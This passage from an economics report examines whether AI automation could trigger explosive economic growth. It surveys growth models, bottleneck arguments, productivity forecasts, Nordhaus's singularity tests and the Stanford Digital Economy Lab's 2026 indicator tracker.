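R is the amount of research and c is a constant. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and it is below one if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. R grows only as fast as the number of researchers when people do the research. If machines do it instead, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines and therefore more research.

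In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson compares this with the old feedback between population and ideas. He says that feedback ended around 1880, when birth rates in the leading economies began to fall, and argues that AI could restore it with machines in place of people. The argument is strongest for someone who already believes growth accelerated continuously before 1800.

Whether the new loop would make growth accelerate indefinitely depends on how much of the economy becomes automated. In the table, θ is the capital share in producing goods.

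| What machines do | Growth accelerates without end if |
|---|---|
| All research, while goods still depend on workers | λ is greater than β |
| All research, while capital and labour make goods with an elasticity of one | λ / (1 − θ) is greater than β |
| All research and all production of goods | λ is greater than zero |

For the American economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ is only about a third of β. If so, automating research alone would not make growth accelerate. With an elasticity of one, the capital share would also have to rise above two-thirds, about twice its present level. But even with this low estimate, growth would accelerate if machines did everything.

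Aghion and colleagues show that automating research can lead to infinite output at a finite date even if workers still make all the goods. This result assumes in effect that λ is one and β is below one. Bloom's study casts doubt on it by estimating that β is about three times λ, which would put β at about three if λ is one.

Automating research would produce a burst of progress even if growth did not keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI could match the brain's abilities with the same amount of computation, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity doubles about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate everything else.

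Research on computing may be easier to speed up. Trammell and Korinek report evidence that λ is about five times β for chips and also greater than β for software. If so, AI systems that improve their own programs could set off the loop described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in which better AI does more research and that research produces still better AI. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that this software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, and they concern progress in AI, which could accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy did.

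AI research also needs computers for experiments and data for training, and either could run short. *AI R&D* cannot rely only on old data if much of what workers know comes from doing the job. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a feedback loop in which a larger economy produces more data, the data allow machines to take over more tasks, and automation raises output. In the model, either data or capital accumulation alone gives finite growth, but the two together lead to infinite output at a finite date. The model gets this result by assuming that all tasks are alike, so the last is no harder to automate than the first.

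In some theories, more research does not make growth much faster. Experiments may have to follow one another, so a million researchers could not finish much sooner than a thousand. The need for profit may also limit growth. A firm pays for research because its invention will earn money until a better one replaces it. Trammell and Korinek explain that if inventions came too quickly, firms would not have time to recover what they spent.

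*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, but that growth would be only 2.5 percent in 2075 if AI continues the broader historical pattern. Much of the difference between these forecasts seems to come from how long the hardest tasks hold back the rest of the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that machines must take over the vast majority of such tasks before growth can accelerate.

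Growiec and colleagues doubt that growth would accelerate forever, even under full automation. Better programs can get more out of a machine, but only up to a limit, because every physical action needs some energy. In their model, technology (A) approaches a ceiling and growth settles at a constant rate. This result depends partly on their choice to count faster chips as more hardware instead of better technology. The physical argument is sound in the very long run, but it has little bearing on this century unless the ceiling is close.

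### What a computational era would look like in the data

Fast growth does not require a higher capital share, although that is the best-known prediction. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines reproduce themselves but consumer goods still need workers. If the elasticity of substitution in making those goods is exactly one, consumption grows quickly while labour's share of the income from making them stays constant. A steady labour share would therefore be strong evidence against a computational era, but it would not rule one out.

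Machine-only supply chains are closer to the mechanism, because A stays constant as capital grows only if no step in making machines runs short of workers, from mining the metal to installing the finished robot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "industrial explosion" for the self-sustaining physical growth that would follow once robots were sufficiently integrated into industry. This growth would show up in the number of factories and the quantity of goods, but not necessarily in share prices or GDP. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes the ability of machines to reproduce from the ability to finance that reproduction, since a robot industry could make all of its own parts and still depend on outside investors.

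Energy use should grow with the stock of hardware, although efficiency gains can hide this for decades. The energy needed for a given amount of computing has halved about every year and a half for sixty years. People now use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew 20 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 47 years, so growth that fast would have to become much less energy-intensive or slow down within a few decades.

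Under some versions of the theory, these series would give little warning of the change. Trammell and Korinek note that if AI research accelerated first, the change could be well under way before it appeared in ordinary economic statistics.

| Signature | What theory predicts | Reason | Could other causes produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | About 3 percent if A stays near 0.33, and 20 percent or more if A reaches 1 | Growth equals s × A − d and no longer depends on workers | Yes, for a modest rise: a boom, catch-up or a one-time gain. No known cause would keep a leading economy growing 20 percent a year |
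| Labour productivity | Rises at least as fast as output if total hours do not grow | Machines add output without adding hours | Yes: any important new technology, or the loss of low-productivity jobs |
| Capital share | Rises towards one, apart from the share of natural resources | Machines can replace workers in every task, and their number keeps growing | Yes: market power and higher markups |
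| Interest rates | Rise well above their usual level after inflation | Lenders could instead buy machines and earn A − d | Yes: government borrowing, lower saving or higher risk |
| Growth without more workers | Output keeps growing even if total hours fall and workers' skills stop improving | Capital can expand without running short of labour | Yes, if technology is still making workers more productive |
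| Machine-only supply chains | Machines make, move and install other machines without human work | Any step that needed people would eventually limit the number of machines | Hardly, if the whole chain runs without people. Single automated factories are already possible in the industrial era |
| Energy use | Grows with the stock of machines, less any gain in efficiency | Physical action and computing both need energy | Yes: industrialisation, electric heating and cars, or a temporary data-centre boom |

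## Why fast computing may barely change the growth of the whole economy

An economy that ran entirely on machines could keep growing without more workers, but until machines can do every essential task, growth also depends on the tasks they cannot do. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Yet American productivity grew more slowly after about 1970 than before, except during a surge that began in 1995. Economists who expect AI to have a limited effect on growth think this pattern will continue, because an economy needs many things besides computation.

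### Baumol's cost disease and its opposite

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times as much in that time. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying these services as prices rise, a growing share of spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity hardly rises, which can slow the growth of the whole economy.

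Nordhaus worked out when fast productivity growth in one sector raises the growth of the whole economy. Suppose an economy makes only information, where productivity rises fast, and handicrafts, where it rises slowly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, handicrafts eventually take nearly all spending, and total growth falls to the handicraft rate. If it is above one, people switch to information as it gets cheaper, and total growth rises towards the information rate but can't exceed it, however high the elasticity.

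Substitution in production has a stronger effect, because an economy can use its output to make more computers. If computers are good substitutes for workers, they make up a growing share of inputs, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, capital that becomes 10 percent more effective each year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. In the same model, which assumes that workers themselves do not improve, output per worker eventually stops growing if the elasticity is below one. Nordhaus considers this elasticity the critical unknown. His tests on American data showed little sign of an acceleration.

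Fast progress in computing therefore raises the economy's growth rate towards computing's own only if computing products can easily replace other things, either in what people buy or in how firms produce. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson makes a similar point about AI's recent gains. A country would not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling their advice, because the world buys little mathematical advice and better mathematics would barely raise productivity in most other jobs. He thinks AI could likewise make large and accelerating gains in mathematics and coding without changing society much in the near term.

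### A ceiling on output

Suppose computing and human work are equally important to an economy at the start, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the amount of human work stays the same while computing becomes A times as productive, then

output = 2 / (1 + 1/A).

Output starts at 1. When computing becomes ten times as productive, output rises 82 percent, to 2/1.1, or 1.82. If computing becomes infinitely productive, 1/A falls to zero and output is 2, only 10 percent more than after the first tenfold improvement.

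This is a rise in the level of output and cannot sustain faster growth. The table shows what happens if computing becomes ten times as productive every 20 years.

| Years | Productivity of computing at the end | Output at the end | Growth added (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 10 | 1.82 | 3.0 |
| 21–40 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.4 |
| 41–60 | 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.04 |

Even an infinite improvement in computing within the first 20 years would add only 3.5 percent a year. Growth also slows from 5.7 percent in the first year to 1.1 percent in the twentieth, although computing improves at a steady pace.

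Three extra percentage points of growth a year for two decades would still be extraordinary. But the example is generous, because computing starts out as half of the economy. If it started at 5 percent, an infinite improvement in computing would raise output by only 5.3 percent, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year over 20 years.

The Korea Times column *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) contains a similar calculation. AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about a fifth of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by 20 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the rise would be only about 11 percent if workers stayed in their sectors, or 13 percent if some moved to the rest of the economy. The columnist also expects longer lives to be one of AI's early benefits, which would draw more workers into caring for the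 elderly, where AI does little for productivity.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

Some economists who think highly of AI's abilities still expect bottlenecks to limit growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in those abilities is already under way, and that nothing in growth theory rules out growth of 10 or even 100 percent a year. But they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, which is easier to win than a bet on less than 10 percent.

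One suggestion is to ask forecasters how much richer people will be in 15 years before they guess a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. The question is a good way to check that forecasters understand their forecasts. It isn't evidence against fast growth, because a new growth mode would produce output that seems absurd to people used to the old one, as today's output would have seemed in 1750.

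Moll and Imas mainly argue that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives an example of a possible obstacle in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk. However many cancer drugs AI invents, each must still go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

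People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things machines make. This is Baumol's effect again. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods. In the interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas tells Patel that relational goods are goods and services people value partly because a person took part in making them, and that they would stay scarce because the number of people is limited. Patel wonders whether people serving one another could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. His doubt is reasonable, because output also includes investment. If machine owners put most of their income into more machines, total output could grow very quickly even while everyone else spent their money on relational goods.

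Moll and Imas name three further conditions. Someone has to buy the extra output, since firms won't invest to produce things they cannot sell. AI-enabled cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value AI creates. AI also has to automate research, so that technology advances explosively. They believe all of these conditions must hold, which seems too strict. Under full automation, an economy could grow 20 percent a year without any new technology if its machines were productive enough. But such machines don't exist yet, so explosive growth would probably require much faster research over the next 10 to 15 years.

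They add that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, arguing that GDP is a good guide to prosperity for comparing countries or centuries, but a poor one for comparing the different futures technology could bring. People might often be better off in a future where GDP had grown more slowly. Computing could therefore transform daily life without starting a new growth mode.

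### Why one formula gives 0.7 percent and 7 percent

Forecasts for the next decade depend more on how much work AI will do than on the elasticity of substitution. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity by multiplying the same four quantities. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their figures.

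| Quantity | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap comes from several moderate disagreements that multiply. If Acemoglu had changed only the share of GDP that AI could affect, to 60 percent, his estimate would have been 2.0 percent. Also using the higher share of profitable tasks would have raised it to 4.3 percent, and then using the higher cost saving would have raised it to 6.4 percent.

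Neither forecast amounts to a new growth mode. Aghion and Bunel expect a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, less than half the extra growth the United States had between 1995 and 2004. But the formula assumes a fixed set of tasks and a fixed saving on each, and both change as AI improves. Figures chosen in 2024 are therefore a weak guide to the 2030s. The formula also leaves out faster research and most of the investment that AI would prompt.

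### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build a fuller model around a similar product. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. In the model, the American economy consists of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI can either help a worker with a task or take it over. It affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. The model contains no advanced robots. As a first approximation,

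gain in total factor productivity = 0.6 × reach × use × saving.

Here 0.6 is the labour share before AI, reach is the share of human work that AI can affect, and use is the share of that work that people or firms actually do with AI. Saving is the fall in the logarithm of each task's cost. The model then adds investment and unemployment to the formula. Firms need more capital to run the automated tasks, so investment raises output further. Unemployment rises while displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations.

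Without AI, the modelled economy grows 2 percent a year. The scenarios differ mainly in what Korinek and colleagues assume about AI by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
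| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI adds less than half a point to growth in the modest scenario and more than 13 points in the extreme one. As with the estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, the gap comes from multiplying several factors. Reach, use and saving are each about two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario, so their product is 20 times as large.

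The extreme scenario also requires AI to spread very quickly. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when people and firms used AI for an estimated 1.4 percent of human work. In the extreme scenario, this share rises to 30 percent in three and a half years, while the productivity gain on each task roughly doubles. Total factor productivity then grows 7.3 percent a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from added capital. If investors supplied capital less readily, GDP would end up 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would end up 9 percent lower than without AI.

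Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but their equations can be extended to a case where AI eventually does all cognitive work at no cost and every displaced worker finds another job. Output would rise to nearly six times what it would have been without AI. The ratio would level off there because people would still do all the physical and personal work. If the rise took 20 years, it would add about 9 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to about 2 percent. The bottleneck argument therefore doesn't imply that AI's effect must be small, and a one-time rise in output could look like a new growth mode for a generation.

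In the model, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because research budgets grow only in line with GDP, much research still depends on physical tasks, and new ideas do not improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call this result a likely lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one economist who reviewed the model argued that it may understate how much AI could speed up technology. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

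Anthropic also expects that the extreme scenario would require AI systems that improve themselves. The model does not explain such improvement, and the researchers include its results in the cost savings they assume. The model is therefore useful for working out what 15 percent growth would require, but not whether those requirements are realistic. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, though the median answers in their survey of American adults imply something close to the substantial scenario.

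### Whether the bottlenecks would last

People who expect explosive growth can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the slow tasks will stay slow. In the example with two inputs, human work receives 91 percent of income once computing is ten times as productive. Further progress in computing is then worth little, but a machine that could do some of the human work would be worth a great deal, so firms have a strong reason to automate the bottleneck.

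Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy considers whether a few tasks that nobody can automate will hold growth back. He finds some objections to explosive growth partly convincing, but concludes that such growth is plausible by 2100, though far from certain. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly once they could replace people. If computation cost no more than it does today, and an AI worker needed about as much of it as a human brain performs, people would spend much of their extra income on more AI workers. The number of "effective workers", both human and digital, could then grow by more than 10 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge great uncertainty about how much computation such workers would need. Their argument also assumes AI that can replace people in general, which sceptics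 doubt will arrive soon.

Automation raises productivity most when it takes over the last human task. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane with two pilots. Replacing one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the other makes it infinite. If many industries are close to full automation, their productivity figures might give little indication of the jump to come.

Firms can also reorganise work around a bottleneck without automating it. Suppose that in the example above half the people did each kind of work at first, and everyone moved to the slow kind as machines took over the other. Twice as many people would then do the slow work, and the ceiling on output would rise from two to four. Reaching four over 20 years would add about 7 percent a year. Similarly, in Garicano's example of clinical trials, if nine out of ten drugs fail and AI could pick out the ones that work beforehand, the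 same number of trials would produce up to ten times as many useful drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu also points out that growth has sped up greatly before, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Clancy is wary of using growth models so far outside the conditions they describe. Catch-up growth shows that construction, training and administration can expand at that pace, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a leading economy could grow.

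Even bottlenecks that eventually disappear could slow growth for decades. Jones and Tonetti simulated continued automation in a January 2026 draft whose numbers they expected to change. Most of the benefit arrived late. Output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They compared one future in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always keep a small set of tasks, and one in between. Output per person was very similar in all three for the next 75 years.

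Some models give much earlier dates because they leave out bottlenecks. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues found that automating 13 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. They explain in a World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that their model assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, so slow human tasks cannot hold output back. With bottlenecks, automation would have a weaker effect. Their result shows how powerful the feedback from automated research could be, but it is not evidence that bottlenecks don't matter.

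### What would settle the dispute

The dispute depends mainly on how easily computing can replace everything else, and how soon. Existing estimates don't settle this, because all of them are based on machines that could do much less than future AI might. They also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, while Korinek and colleagues report that estimates for tasks range from below one to above one.

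A more useful number to watch is the share of total spending that goes to computing as its price falls. In the example with two inputs, a tenfold improvement cuts computing's share of income from 50 to 9 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, but raises it to 76 percent if the elasticity is 2. The share can also rise when the elasticity is low if machines keep taking over new tasks, which is why the share going to all capital rises from 40 to 55 percent in the extreme scenario. When the share rises for either reason, the economy depends less on slow human work, so growth can speed up.

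According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, forecasters disagree about which jobs AI can automate, how much friction will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. The answers would affect computing's share of spending. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu would have the better case if that share kept rising for years while computing got cheaper, and Moll and Imas would if it stayed small or fell. The share should include what households and firms pay to use computing, but not what technology companies spend on building data centres, which may be only a temporary boom.

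## Tests for an approaching transition in the national accounts

Computing's share of spending is one of several figures that should change if an economy is coming to depend on machines instead of workers. In 2015, Nordhaus proposed a set of tests based on such figures so that economists could track whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating. He revised the tests in 2017 and published the final article in 2021. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a tracker that keeps some of his tests and replaces others.

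### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests come from Nordhaus's simulation of an economy in which steadily improving capital can easily replace labour. He defined a "singularity" as growth above 20 percent a year. In the simulation, growth passes that level at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He then checked whether American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015, resembled the early part of the simulation.

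Nordhaus first asked whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, as the model requires. The studies he reviewed gave values from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology had improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if it had steadily favoured one of them. He called the result ambiguous. He also estimated how easily information-processing equipment replaces other capital. This elasticity was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.7 after 2000, because the equipment's share of all capital fell even as it kept getting cheaper.

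Productivity growth should rise as machines take over more of the work, although many other things could raise it too. Instead, growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s, dropped after 1970 and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.

The capital share, which should rise as machines replace workers, gave more support for an approaching transition. Nordhaus counted all income except workers' pay as capital income and found that capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years.

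He also expected the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, to grow faster and faster relative to output. Instead, it shrank relative to output by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s and 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. The ratio of computers to output grew 21 percent a year in the 1990s, but computers made up only 0.7 percent of private capital at the start of that decade.

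The fifth test was whether information capital was becoming a larger share of all capital. Nordhaus defined information capital broadly, as information-processing equipment plus intellectual property, which includes software, research and entertainment.

| Share of private capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
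| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The combined share of the two main categories of information capital rose from 4.6 to 10.1 percent. Nordhaus counted this as a positive result, but calculated that information capital would not reach 80 percent until around 2150 if its share kept growing at its 1960–2012 pace.

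Finally, Nordhaus looked for productivity growth that official statistics miss. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that the statistics failed to capture much of what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus answered that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, so much of the missing progress should appear as higher productivity in the industries that buy the technology. For example, if statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline seems to produce more from the same inputs. But productivity growth in industries outside computing showed no general acceleration up to 2014.

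Consumers' purchases of information technology were harder to dismiss. They came to about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Nordhaus calculated that underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would hide only 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy. He made an arithmetic error, and the correct figure is 0.25 points, which is a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000–14 but still far too little to conceal a new growth mode.

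### Why he concluded that a transition was not near

Two tests were positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". A separate check of consumer spending supported this conclusion, because the goods whose prices fell fastest had lost a little of their share of spending. In the 2015 version, he had tested capital goods prices and wage growth instead of substitution and measurement error. Both tests were negative, since capital goods were getting cheaper relative to wages more slowly than in the 1990s, and wage growth had fallen from 2.0 to 1.1 percent a year.

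The tally of positive and negative results is less decisive than it looks. In the 2015 version, Nordhaus points out that the capital share and the information share, the two tests that came out positive, are largely immune to errors in measuring prices because both compare sums of money. His projected dates for these tests also favour the sceptics, because he extended past trends at a constant pace, while his model implies that capital would accumulate faster and faster.

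One participant in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted Nordhaus's tests as some evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The participant also argued that periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so the slow growth of recent decades should delay the explosion in Roodman's model by at least 20 to 40 years.

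Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* treated the result as a failure of Nordhaus's particular model, since four of its six predictions had the wrong sign. This conclusion is narrower and safer than Nordhaus's own. The data count against a gradual acceleration already under way by about 2014, but they provide much less evidence about one that might start later or have another cause.

### What the Stanford lab kept, dropped and added

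The lab launched its tracker as the Takeoff Tracker on June 10, 2026, and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the change the lab is looking for as at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. Its main example is an economy in which the need for labour no longer limits output, which is what this report calls the computational era.

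The lab kept the tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because consistent, up-to-date estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity growth, for which no regular figures exist, but hopes to add it later using its own research on benefits that GDP leaves out.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it thinks the ratio could move either way, while Nordhaus expected it to rise. Firms might accumulate a lot of machinery before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio, but in an economy driven by capital, each machine would eventually produce more, which would lower it. The growth formula for an economy run by machines supports the lab's view. In the earlier examples, capital was worth three years of output when growth was 3 percent,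 but only one year when growth was 20 percent. Nordhaus's own equations also imply that output per machine eventually rises. The ratio rises in his model only if each improved machine counts as several old ones, and even then it levels off.

The lab added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and a less familiar measure, the network-adjusted capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. For an industry i, it is

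c_i = k_i + the sum over all suppliers j of a_ij × c_j.

Here k_i is the part of industry i's revenue that goes to its own capital, a_ij is what industry i spends on supplies from industry j per dollar of revenue, and c_j is industry j's network-adjusted share.

Suppose an electronics maker pays 30 cents of each dollar to its owners, 30 cents to its workers and 40 cents to suppliers, and half of the suppliers' revenue eventually goes to capital. The network-adjusted share is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 50 percent. If the maker replaces all its workers with machines and charges the same prices, the share rises to 80 percent. The other 20 percent still goes to the suppliers' workers. The share would reach 100 percent only if the whole supply chain had no workers, which the lab interprets as machinery that fully reproduces itself.

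The lab tracks this share for electronics and also records the highest share in any industry. The electronics figure is more informative, because a company that rents out buildings may pay nearly all its income to owners even though its buildings are not used to produce more buildings.

### How the tracker classifies an indicator

The lab first fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually with data from 1997 to 2019. It allows for the tendency of one unusually high reading to follow another. A share, p, cannot exceed 100 percent, so for shares the lab fits the trend to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit.

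Next, the lab uses the fitted trend to simulate many alternative histories and fits a new trend to each one. The spread of these trends reflects how uncertain the original estimate is. From each new trend, the lab then simulates readings for the years after 2019, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level, so the readings scatter around the 2010 value.

The lab compares the average of the latest year of actual data with the simulated averages. It treats a result at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations as evidence against a transformation, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence for a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence.

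Holding the trend flat can change a reading from neutral to strong. Suppose a share was 40 percent in 2010, had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a year, and typically differs from its trend by about one percentage point. Ignoring uncertainty about the trend itself, the 95th percentile of the simulated range is about 41.6 percent. If the share continued to rise at its old pace, it would pass that level in 2018 and reach 43.2 percent by 2026, well into the strong category. If the lab had extended the trend instead, it would have expected 43.2 percent in 2026 and classified the same reading as neutral.

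The lab chose this deliberately, so that a helpful trend would count as evidence if it continued, and an indicator that had been falling before 2019 would count as positive only if it recovered. That is reasonable for someone who suspects, as Growiec does, that a transition began decades ago, but it is a poor way to find out whether anything changed after generative AI arrived.

Each reading of the growth indicators covers only one year, so evidence does not build up over time. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and its average rises permanently from 2 to 3 percent. A typical year would then fall at about the 69th percentile of the old distribution, which counts as neutral, and only about one year in eight would count as strong evidence. The tracker could therefore miss a lasting one-point rise indefinitely, though it would immediately detect growth of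 20 percent.

### The readings for July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classified its 12 indicators as follows.

| Indicator | Evidence for a transformation | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Real interest rate, 10-year | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
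| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Recovering since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
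| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Around average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* counted no indicator as contradictory, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. The only change since the launch was in the rating of real interest rates, which had been neutral in the June version. The lab's comment on them had not changed, so they had probably crossed the 80th percentile by only a little. In mid-November the lab's overview page, *AI Economic Indicators*, still listed 12 indicators and reported no decisive evidence.

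If all 12 indicators had been flat since 2010, chance alone would put two or three at or above the 80th percentile and two or three at or below the 20th. The actual counts were six and zero. This looks like more than luck, but the indicators are not independent. Three describe the make-up of business capital and two describe energy. Some were rising long before 2019, and the method scores them higher for continuing to rise.

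Both strong signals belong to this group and closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus found positive with data from before 2016. The capital share and the share of software and research in business assets had both been rising for decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The software and research share also measures more than computing. In Nordhaus's figures for 2012, research made up more than twice as much of private capital as software did, and a drug company's laboratory work counts as research whether or not computers do any of it.

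The mild signal from information-processing equipment is more recent, but its share was last this high at the end of the dot-com boom, and no new growth mode followed. Higher prices may also be raising that share, because the lab values equipment at current cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that building data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. A firm with the same number of chips would then appear to hold more information capital.

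The tracker provides some evidence that the source of growth is changing, but none that total growth has already risen. The neutral productivity readings are consistent with Carollo and colleagues' view that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar pattern in its own indicators, published in July, with real effects in certain parts of the economy but limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment.

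### Other reasons for capital's share to rise

Workers' share of American income reached record lows in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures this share for businesses outside farming and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that the labour share fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter to 52.9 percent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) gives slightly lower figures for both quarters and an average of about 55.6 percent for the decade so far.

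A measure for the whole economy counts only employees' pay and benefits. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that these had fallen to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDP measured by adding up incomes) by the third quarter. In 1970 the share was about 58 percent.

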